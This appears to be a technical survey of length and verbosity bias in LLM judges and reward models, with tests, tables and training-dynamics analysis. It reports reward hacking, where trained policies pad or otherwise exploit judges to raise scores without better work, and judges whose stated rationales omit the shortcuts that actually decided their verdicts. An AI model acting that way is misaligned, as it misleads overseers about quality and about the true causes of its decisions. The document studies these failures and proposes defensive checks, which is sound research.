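Neither half of the test is enough alone. A filler score near zero could come from a judge that recognizes padding or from one that guesses. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also did well on the truncated pairs, which shows that they detected missing content. The two Gemini judges' perfect truncation scores are less informative, because a preference for length would raise them.

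With 50 pairs, each filler score has a margin of error of up to 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer text, but Claude's score of −0.12 is compatible with no preference.

Another limitation is that the "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the result still measures a preference for longer text, but in those 16 pairs the longer text was the original. Some of the real expansions may also have made a 64-word answer easier to understand.

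Human ratings of the same pairs would show whether a tie is the right verdict. Soumik collected human ratings only for a separate test of formatting, in which each pair had the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Two human raters preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judge models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. For every judge except Llama, the preference for markdown was stronger than any preference for longer or shorter responses. Since long responses often have more headings and lists, some apparent verbosity bias may be a preference for formatting. A padding test should keep the formatting the same.

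### Why two studies of the same judges disagree

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges. They used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot responses, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The largest value was 0.0103. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21:

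| Judge | Filler pairs, plain prompt | Filler pairs, step-by-step prompt | Correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 0.0035 |

The choice of judge explains much of the variation within the filler test, but it can't explain the gap between the two studies.

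Part of that gap comes from the difference between the tasks. The two responses in a filler pair have nearly the same content, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. On MT-Bench, one response is often plainly better, so length is less likely to change the result.

But in Soumik's sample, human annotators rated 97 of the 400 MT-Bench comparisons as ties. If Llama's preference of 0.44 affected only those 24% of comparisons, it would still add about 0.24 × 0.44, or 0.11, to its overall preference for longer responses. The correlation would be about as large, roughly a hundred times the reported 0.0011. Better responses would have to be shorter on average to cancel this out, and the cancellation would have to be nearly exact for every judge.

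The measure itself may therefore be faulty. Even if length and verdict were unrelated, random variation in a sample of this size would typically produce correlations of around 0.01, and nearly all of the 21 values are smaller. The calculation may mishandle the order of the responses. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. If it picks the longer response both times, its verdict is "A" in one order and "B" in the other. Unless the calculation also reverses the length difference, the two verdicts cancel out, and even a strongly biased judge has a correlation close to zero.

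It is unknown whether this happened. Anyone using this measure can check for the problem by first scoring an artificial judge that always picks the longer response. The correlation for that judge should be strongly positive.

Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, and they do not claim that verbosity bias has disappeared. Their finding is therefore a weak reason to skip the test on a new judge. The filler results don't show how often length would change a verdict in ordinary use.

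Asking judges for an explicit analysis before the verdict raised their average preference for longer text from 0.18 to 0.30 (step-by-step column). The changes for individual judges are uncertain with only 50 pairs, but none of the five moved towards preferring shorter text. The same prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%, so a prompt can improve a judge's overall agreement while making it favour long responses more.

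### When better answers really are longer

Some questions require long answers. A client who asks a lawyer to compare three financing options needs the terms, risks and next steps for each, and a response that covers only one option is both shorter and worse because it omits the other two. Correcting for length in such cases could remove some of the difference in quality that the judge is supposed to measure.

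*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used practicing lawyers as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts varied qualities such as depth of analysis and completeness. The response labeled better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time.

To reverse the length difference, the researchers kept the excellent response and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. Its target length was:

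$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

Here w_E is the length of the excellent response and w_B is the length of the original weaker one. If the excellent response has 1,500 words and the weaker one has 750, the new version of the weaker response should have 2,250. It then goes from being 750 words shorter than the excellent response to 750 words longer.

Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 new comparisons. The excellent response had won 70.3% of these pairs before the change and won only 43.7% afterwards. To divide its original advantage into two parts, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps exactly as much as being shorter hurts, and that nothing else changes:

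$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

L is the part of the original advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between the two win rates, (70.3 − 43.7)/2, or 13.3 points. The average of the two win rates is 57.0%, which is 7.0 points above 50%, so Q is 7.0 points. About two thirds of the original advantage was therefore associated with length, but the uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q.

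These figures don't prove that the lawyers were biased. A model that has to write three times as many words may add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to change their minds. The word target could also have made the new responses worse in other ways, which would hide some of the preference for length.

If longer responses win partly through useful content and partly through bias, the fair win rate for the excellent responses lies between 57.0%, the rate after removing everything associated with length, and 70.3%, the raw rate. A developer comparing two models can likewise treat the length-controlled and raw win rates as bounds. If the same model wins on both, the conclusion is fairly safe. If not, someone has to read the responses and decide whether the extra text is useful.

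The same data show how matching by length can mislead. Reversing the length difference lowered the win rate by 26.7 points, an effect that the original comparisons alone would hardly suggest. In those comparisons, the better response won 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest length differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

One explanation is that the lawyers noticed which response was longer but gave little weight to how much longer it was. Choosing pairs with small length differences wouldn't remove this effect, because the better response was still nearly always the longer one. It would also be hard to separate the effect of length from that of quality with a regression, since there were almost no cases in which the better response was shorter.

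### Reward models that favor or penalize long solutions

Scalar reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five of them solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one, with average lengths of 184, 171 and 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether it is concise or verbose. The table gives the percentage of problems on which it did:

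| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, seemed to identify 83.7% of the verbose correct solutions, but it did no better than chance when lengths were similar. The four newer models more often preferred an incorrect solution when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long responses, and they seem to have overcorrected.

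A small language model wrote the verbose versions, so some may contain new mistakes or confusing steps that a reward model should penalize. The 25-point drop for AllenAI-Llama-8B is probably too large to come only from these flaws.

The correction in the last column works inside the reward model. Before producing a reward, the model represents a response as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these representations over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the direction p from one average to the other. They then removed that direction from every representation:

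$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

For example, if p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), the corrected representation is (0, 2). The reward can no longer depend on the first number, whether that number previously raised or lowered it.

For the four newer models, the correction raised accuracy on verbose solutions by 2 to 19 points and changed accuracy on concise ones by less than one point. The smallest gain, for Skywork-Llama-8B, was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about chance, which is the right outcome because its earlier accuracy had depended on length.

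The method also changed which of 64 candidate responses a reward model chose for an AlpacaEval prompt. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. For this test, the researchers estimated a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts, so the correction may need new examples for each kind of task.

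A correlation between reward and length can be misleading when it mixes different prompts. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards correlated with length at +0.27, although the model penalized verbose solutions in the mathematics test. The longer responses in RewardBench 2 may have been better. Subtracting a fixed amount for every word to remove the positive correlation would have increased the penalty on verbose solutions.

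Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, likewise found that corrections for length often overshoot and hurt later performance. They argue for adaptive correction instead of a single length penalty. A developer using the AlpacaEval regression could adapt it by estimating φ separately for short factual questions and for requests for detailed analysis. But a high φ for detailed analysis could mean either that these requests need long answers or that the judge can't check the answers and relies on length. Padding a sample of those responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

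Length bias also affects process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. *CoLD* (Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing, 2025) reports that these models give longer steps higher scores even when the meaning and logic are unchanged. If a solver uses the scores to choose each step, this bias can lengthen the solution. The paper proposes combining a length penalty with a second model that learns to predict how much of each score comes from length. Training this model together with the process reward model discourages changes in score when only the length changes.

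### Testing a judge before correcting it

For a judge already in use, these checks cover most of the problems above:

1. Take 400 responses of the kind the judge will see and add filler to each, keeping the formatting the same. With that many pairs, the preference score has a margin of error of at most 0.10. Show each pair in both orders and average the two results before calculating the score.
2. Remove an important part from another 100 responses. If the judge doesn't notice, a neutral score on the filler pairs means little.
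3. Add pairs in which a short correct response faces a long incorrect one, and an equal number with the lengths reversed. Compare the judge's accuracy on the two groups.
4. Ask a few people to judge some of the filler pairs. If they also prefer the longer versions, the filler is probably useful content.

If the judge favors filler, a better prompt or different training data is worth trying before a numerical correction, because either can change individual verdicts. After any correction, the developer should repeat the third check. If accuracy on long correct responses has fallen below accuracy on short correct ones, the correction has gone too far.

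## Checking whether a long explanation is a better one

Extra words in a judge's explanation can change what a reader believes even when they don't change the verdict. The reader may be a person checking the judge's work or a second judge that grades an answer along with its reasoning.

In the example about study notes on American history, JudgeLRM's trace includes the criticism that response 1 gives the wrong founding year. This criticism is correct, since response 1 gives 1775, and it could persuade a reader that the verdict is right. But it may not have caused the verdict, because the judge might have scored the repetitive paragraph just as low without detecting the wrong date. A longer rationale can be more persuasive without being more correct or closer to the real cause of the verdict, so each property needs its own test.

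### What length does to human readers

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence made people's estimates more accurate.

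People also tend to rate longer explanations by other people as more useful. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied a tournament in which forecasters explained their predictions about world events. Other participants rated the usefulness of 5,190 of these explanations. An explanation's average rating correlated at 0.62 with the square root of its word count, but at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast.

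Forecasters who wrote more on average were also more accurate over a season, with a correlation of about 0.30. Length could therefore help a reader choose between forecasters. But a judge model is a single author, so this correlation gives no reason to trust its longer rationales more than its shorter ones.

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested judges' rationales directly. The judges compare two Japanese recordings with an English original, then choose an overall winner and give a verdict on each of five dimensions, such as emotion and timing. Japanese speakers listened to the recordings and read two anonymous rationales that supported the same overall winner.

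One comparison used two judges whose rationales averaged about 488 and 322 tokens. Listeners preferred the longer rationale in 15 of 25 judgments and the shorter one in 5, and they preferred the longer one's use of audible evidence 13 to 2. But the judge that wrote more did worse on the five dimensions, with an average F1 of 44.6 against 52.2, although it picked the correct overall winner slightly more often. Listeners also favored its rationales mainly when at least one dimension verdict was wrong or both judges had picked the wrong winner.

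This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that length persuaded people. The two judges learned from different teacher models, so their rationales differed in style as well as length. Individual preferences were also unreliable. When the researchers repeated a comparison, the overall preference matched only 27% of the time, below the roughly 33% expected from choosing at random among the three options.

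A judge can learn to use evidence better without a length reward. Huo and colleagues also trained a judge with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its verdicts. In 11 of 28 judgments, listeners found its rationales better supported by audible evidence after this training than before, and in one they found them worse supported.

To test whether length persuades or informs, a developer can take 100 verdicts, half of them right and half wrong, and prepare a short and a long rationale for each. Readers see one version of each and estimate the chance that the verdict is right. Suppose these are their average estimates:

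| | Short rationale | Long rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Judge was right | 72% | 82% |
| Judge was wrong | 58% | 68% |

The long version raises readers' confidence by 10 points whether or not the judge was right, so it persuades them without helping them catch mistakes. If their confidence in the wrong verdicts had fallen to 45%, the extra text would have been useful. Compressing the long rationale while keeping every claim tests the effect of wording alone, while running the judge at a shorter setting also tests the effect of any additional claims.

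### Whether the reasons are correct

A long explanation can be worth reading because it contains more true findings. The best-known case for longer critiques comes from CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

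The researchers could also adjust how comprehensive the critiques were. Longer lists of faults caught more real bugs but also included more invented problems and trivial complaints. Human reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer problems. The model is old by current standards, but the trade-off applies to any judge rewarded for listing more faults.

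Precision and recall, which the first section used for verdicts, can describe this trade-off for reasons. Here, precision is the share of the rationale's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the response's known flaws that it finds. Suppose a response has five known flaws and a judge writes two critiques of it:

| | Claims | True claims | Known flaws found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
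| Short critique | 4 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| Long critique | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 60% |

If checking a claim takes two minutes, a reader spends 12 minutes on the six extra claims and finds one more flaw. That is worth the time if the flaw is a security bug, but not if it is a clumsy sentence in a chatbot's reply. If nobody checks the claims and the judge bases its verdict on them, the three false ones could make a good response lose the comparison.

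Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared judges' reasons with human ones. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve judges then did the same, either covering all the criteria in one call or using a separate call for each. Separate calls roughly doubled the length of the rationales. The other figures are average scores, in percent, from a model that estimates whether one text follows from another:

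| | All criteria in one call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale length | 32.9 tokens | 65.3 tokens |
| Judge's points that the human reason supports | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Judge's points that the human reason contradicts | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Human points that the judge covers | 29.4 | 31.1 |
| Rationales that imply the human's choice | 52.0 | 49.6 |

The longer rationales covered slightly more of the human reasons and contradicted them slightly less, but a much smaller share of their content was supported by those reasons. Some of that drop is almost inevitable, because the human reasons averaged about 30 words, and a judge that writes twice as much will make points that the annotator left out, some of which may be valid. Agreement between the verdicts and the human choices also fell by 3.0 F1 points. The call format changed along with the length, so the comparison can't show that length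 caused any of these differences.

Mikhailov and colleagues also tested whether a judge's rationale shows signs that its verdict is wrong. They gave people rationales without the question or the responses and asked which response each one favored. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers inferred the judge's choice from 87% of the rationales and the human choice from only 2%. The judges had written coherent cases for the wrong response, so checking that a rationale matches its verdict won't reveal these errors.

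The content of the reasons was more informative. Rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21–23% of the human reasoning, compared with 36–39% for right ones. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with a single annotator, whose choice a second person reviewed, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

Developers can test correctness on their own task by splitting each rationale into separate claims and having someone mark each one true, false or impossible to check. A different person should list the response's flaws without reading the rationale, which would draw their attention to whatever the judge mentioned. For the study notes, "response 1 gives the wrong founding year" counts as one true claim, and a later sentence calling response 2 "more specific" adds at most one more, however many times the judge rephrases it.

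Whoever checks the claims in an explanation needs access to the evidence. Huo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the speech rationales from their text alone. Its scores for how precisely a rationale located its evidence predicted listeners' preferences only slightly better than chance, and its count of specific details did no better than chance. A rationale that names the exact word on which a speaker hesitates sounds well supported even if the speaker never hesitated.

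### When another judge reads the reasoning

Developers usually hide a policy's reasoning from the judge. Showing it could help the judge spot a bad step that isn't visible in the final answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Ten judges marked answers as right or wrong, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. The judges gave their verdicts without any reasoning of their own.

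These are the results for five of the judges on 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and got only 23% of them right.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | With reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
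| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judges, in the first two rows, accepted many more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning. The stronger judges, DeepSeek and Claude, rejected more answers, both wrong and right. Claude caught most of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

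Overall accuracy can hide this problem. On grade-school math, where 94% of the answers were right, showing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because it began to accept almost everything. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. This made the text longer without changing the answers, about 45% of which were right in this test. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always make a judge more likely to accept an answer. But a judge that rejects nearly every answer because of irrelevant statements is grading how well the reasoning reads, and so it rejects many right answers.

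Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar effect in 14 judges that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation attached to it:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
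|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 13 points, and ordinary explanations lowered it as much as arguments built from persuasion techniques did. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also stopped rejecting many right answers.

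Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its willingness to accept. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects, the two measures are:

$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \frac{z(W) + z(R)}{2}$$

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means it accepts more readily.

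Without an explanation, the average rates give z(0.424) = −0.19 and z(0.233) = −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With a plain justification, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges became much more lenient but hardly better at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues reach the same conclusion from each judge's separate results, where the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

An explanation had to support the particular answer to produce this effect, as a fluent model's explanations do by default. Explanations with no content specific to the question made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter.

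Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they read explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions. Newer models may therefore resist this kind of persuasion in some settings, but a developer can't assume this without testing.

Other experiments show that text that resembles reflection but adds no argument can also sway judges. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect, and *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found it in both ordinary and reasoning models.

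The simplest protection is to hide the reasoning from a judge that only has to grade the answer. If the judge must grade the reasoning too, it can first answer the question itself. When wrong answers came with persuasive explanations, answering first raised the average rejection rate by 13% in relative terms, and an instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. The effects varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B.

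A developer should measure how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, both with and without the reasoning. A small set of answers known to be wrong is essential, because a judge that accepts everything scores highly when most answers are right.

### Whether the rationale caused the verdict

A rationale can be persuasive and correct but still omit what decided the verdict. You can test for this by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and seeing whether it changes.

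Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of responses, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the labels and left the responses alone. The shift is how much more often the judge chose a response when it carried the favored label. They also counted how often the judge's stated reason mentioned the label. The pairs were either factual explanations or creative stories:

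| Judge | Label | Task | Shift, in points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | 0 | 25% |

The first two rows show heavy reliance on hidden shortcuts. Reading all of Claude 3 Haiku's reasons would not have revealed that the date decided most of its verdicts on stories. In the last two rows, the judges often mentioned ethnicity even though swapping the labels barely affected their choices. Whether a judge mentions a factor is therefore only weak evidence of whether that factor influenced its verdict.

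These judges are older models, and they were required to give their choice before their reason. But even a trace written before the verdict may leave out the real cause of the verdict, because the judge may have picked a winner before writing its first sentence.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, extend the method to the wording of explanations. Their judges compare a summary from a language model with one from an older automatic system. The labels identifying the source of each summary are correct, reversed, missing or replaced by a meaningless badge. The researchers count how often the verdict changes and, when it doesn't, measure how much the explanation changes. If reversing the labels changes the explanation but not the verdict, and the texts are the same, the judge has fitted its reasons to the labels.

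They found substantial effects of this kind and reduced them by making the judge record its evidence before scoring. For each criterion, the judge writes notes that quote the source. It can't edit these notes afterwards and must base its scores on them alone. This addresses the order problem more directly than asking for a longer trace, although a judge could still choose quotations that support a winner it already prefers.

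For a judge in use, two experiments cover most of what a developer needs to know about causes.

One check is to move a suspected shortcut from one response to the other, and the filler from the verbosity test works well for this. An evaluator can take 200 pairs, add filler to the first response in each, and record the judge's verdicts and rationales. The evaluator then restores the first response, adds filler to the second, and runs the judge again. If the judge picks the first response 120 times when it has the filler and 80 times when the second has it, the shift is (120 − 80)/200, or 20 percentage points.

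The next step is to read the rationales for the pairs where the verdict changed. If they rarely mention length, reading rationales would not have revealed the bias. Some may call the padded response "more thorough", which is false because the filler added no content, and which hides the effect of length.

If the rationale cites the wrong founding year in response 1, one test is to correct the year and run the judge again. The year mattered if the score for response 1 rises. The score is a better measure here than the verdict because response 1 has so many other faults that it would probably lose anyway. If the judge only picks a winner, the probability of its choice can replace the score. Repeating the judgment several times before and after the edit helps separate a real change from random variation, and an unrelated correction of the same size can serve as a control.

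The deletion test described earlier can't replace these experiments, because it can't reveal an influence that is missing from the trace. In the Haiku case, deleting sentences from the explanation would not have revealed the date label's influence.

A rationale that fails these tests can still help someone reviewing the response. The founding year is wrong whether or not the error influenced the judge, and a person can check it in seconds. But the developer can't use such rationales to audit the judge for bias or to predict how it will decide the next pair.

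## Using the judge to train another model

A judge that slightly favors long responses may do little harm when it ranks two models on a benchmark, but in training the effect of that preference can build up over thousands of updates.

### How a small preference builds up

In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues give an example in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores an overlong reply higher than a concise one. The prompt, about a petition, asks for 66 words. The reward model gives a 688-word reply 0.37 and a 58-word reply 0.22, but human raters gave the long reply 1 out of 5 and the short one 4. If these two replies formed a GRPO group, the long one would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1.

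A single update that favors length hardly changes the policy, but a judge's consistent preference for length adds up over many updates. Judges also make many mistakes unrelated to length, which mostly cancel out over time.

Suppose a policy can write a concise or a padded version of an answer, and starts by choosing each half the time. Each update shifts the log-odds towards the padded version by 0.005 on average, plus a random error of about 0.05 in either direction. After 1,000 updates, the average shifts add up to 5, while the random errors typically add up to 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. A shift of 5 alone would make the policy choose the padded version 99% of the time. The average shift outweighs the random errors over many updates, even though it is a tenth the size of the typical error in a single update. Real updates get smaller as the policy becomes more one-sided, so the change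 would take longer.

With GRPO, the pressure on length within a group has a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} A_i L_i = \rho\,\sigma_L$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the lengths of the responses, and σ is the standard deviation of those lengths. As with the small length bonus described earlier, the size of the score differences cancels out. Taking the probability-weighted average of a judge's possible scores to avoid ties can therefore turn a tiny length preference into a full-sized reward.

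*Cliff* (2026) derives a similar rule for training on correct answers. If every token counts equally, without the division by output length described earlier, GRPO lengthens outputs only when the correct ones are longer than the incorrect ones, so a policy can't gain from length alone. Training on a judge's scores can reward length itself, because those scores can rise with length even when quality doesn't.

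### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced length preferences from the labels to the final policy. They trained scalar reward models on three preference datasets, then used those reward models to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO.

| Dataset | Pairs where the label favors the longer response | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length |
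|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from sorting responses into groups of similar length. Suppose a policy's short responses rise from a score of 5.0 to 5.2 and its long ones from 7.0 to 7.2, while the share of long ones grows from 20% to 80%. The average score rises by 1.4 points, but only 0.2 of that, or 14%, comes from better scores at the same length.

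WebGPT had the weakest length preference in its labels but the largest increase in response length, so a developer can't judge the risk of longer responses from the labels alone. The WebGPT reward model matched only 61.5% of the labels, not much more than the 55.7% it would get by always choosing the longer response, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn from noisy labels.

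Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models simulating annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. They preferred policies trained with the learned reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

The annotators may have favored length too, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Training towards a length target must have changed something besides length, perhaps making the responses more descriptive.

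Balancing the training pairs by length had mixed results. On Stack, the policy's responses became shorter than the starting model's, and annotators preferred them to responses from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely fell, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Another option is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from its starting model. In theory, if the judge gives the padded version Δ more reward and the penalty has weight λ, training multiplies the odds of padding by at most:

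$$e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

With Δ = 0.1 and the experiments' standard weight of 0.04, a policy that padded half the time would end up padding 92% of the time. With a weight of 0.12, it would end up padding 70% of the time. In practice, the higher weight cut WebGPT responses from 230 tokens to 120 but did not change response length on RLCD, and annotators liked the resulting policies less on all three datasets.

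### Length in newer training runs

Judges have improved greatly since 2023, but policies trained against them still often write longer responses. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. The judges marked each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

Average response length rose from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900 on both, just under the cap of 5,000. This happened with every judge tested. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of responses hit the cap before finishing.

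Some of that growth may be useful, since a longer answer can meet more criteria. But a rubric that mostly awards points for what an answer includes gives the policy little reason to leave anything out. Plesner and colleagues did not test how much of the extra text was padding, and they used no effective KL penalty.

Similar growth occurred in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), where outputs grew without bound when the researchers removed the length penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that rescaling rewards by relative length reduced token use while preserving or improving capability, both with learned rewards and with checkable answers. Much of the usual growth is therefore probably unnecessary.

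Even a small increase in length can lower scores on tasks that need short answers. Raj and colleagues trained their Indic model against a judge that scored 90.8% on RM-Bench. The model gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark, but it began to wrap short factual answers in full sentences, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. Its responses contained the right answer about as often as before, but F1 scores for overlap with the reference answer fell by 24 to 38 points. For example, if a response contains all three tokens of the reference answer plus twelve others, recall is 100% but precision is 3/15, so F1 is 33%.

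They recovered most of that loss by training the policy to match its own earlier version, which still gave short answers. Pushing the weights further in the direction of the judge's training made the loss worse.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploiting surface traits, such as verbosity, as its most common form, because producing those traits is easier than reasoning better. The mathematics tests in the section on equal length showed that some newer reward models penalize long solutions instead. A policy trained against one of those models could learn to leave out useful steps.

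### The Meta and Yale experiment

A judge that reasons for longer might notice padding and other tricks that it would miss when scoring quickly. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested reasoning judges in policy training in March 2026. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of those scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models.

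Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others reasoned before scoring, which they learned by imitating the reference judge's traces before GRPO. Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train policies from three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty, tried at four strengths with the largest judge, didn't prevent it either.

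The reference scores of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak, and the scores of policies trained with it eventually fell, though less severely than with judges that didn't reason.

Liu and colleagues then varied how long the 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned, by having it imitate traces that the reference judge wrote at different effort settings:

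| Reasoning effort | Average trace, in tokens | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 | Lowest, with the most severe hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 | Better, especially for one of the three policies |
| High | 982 | 89.34 | Highest |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Small disagreements lower the score less than large ones.

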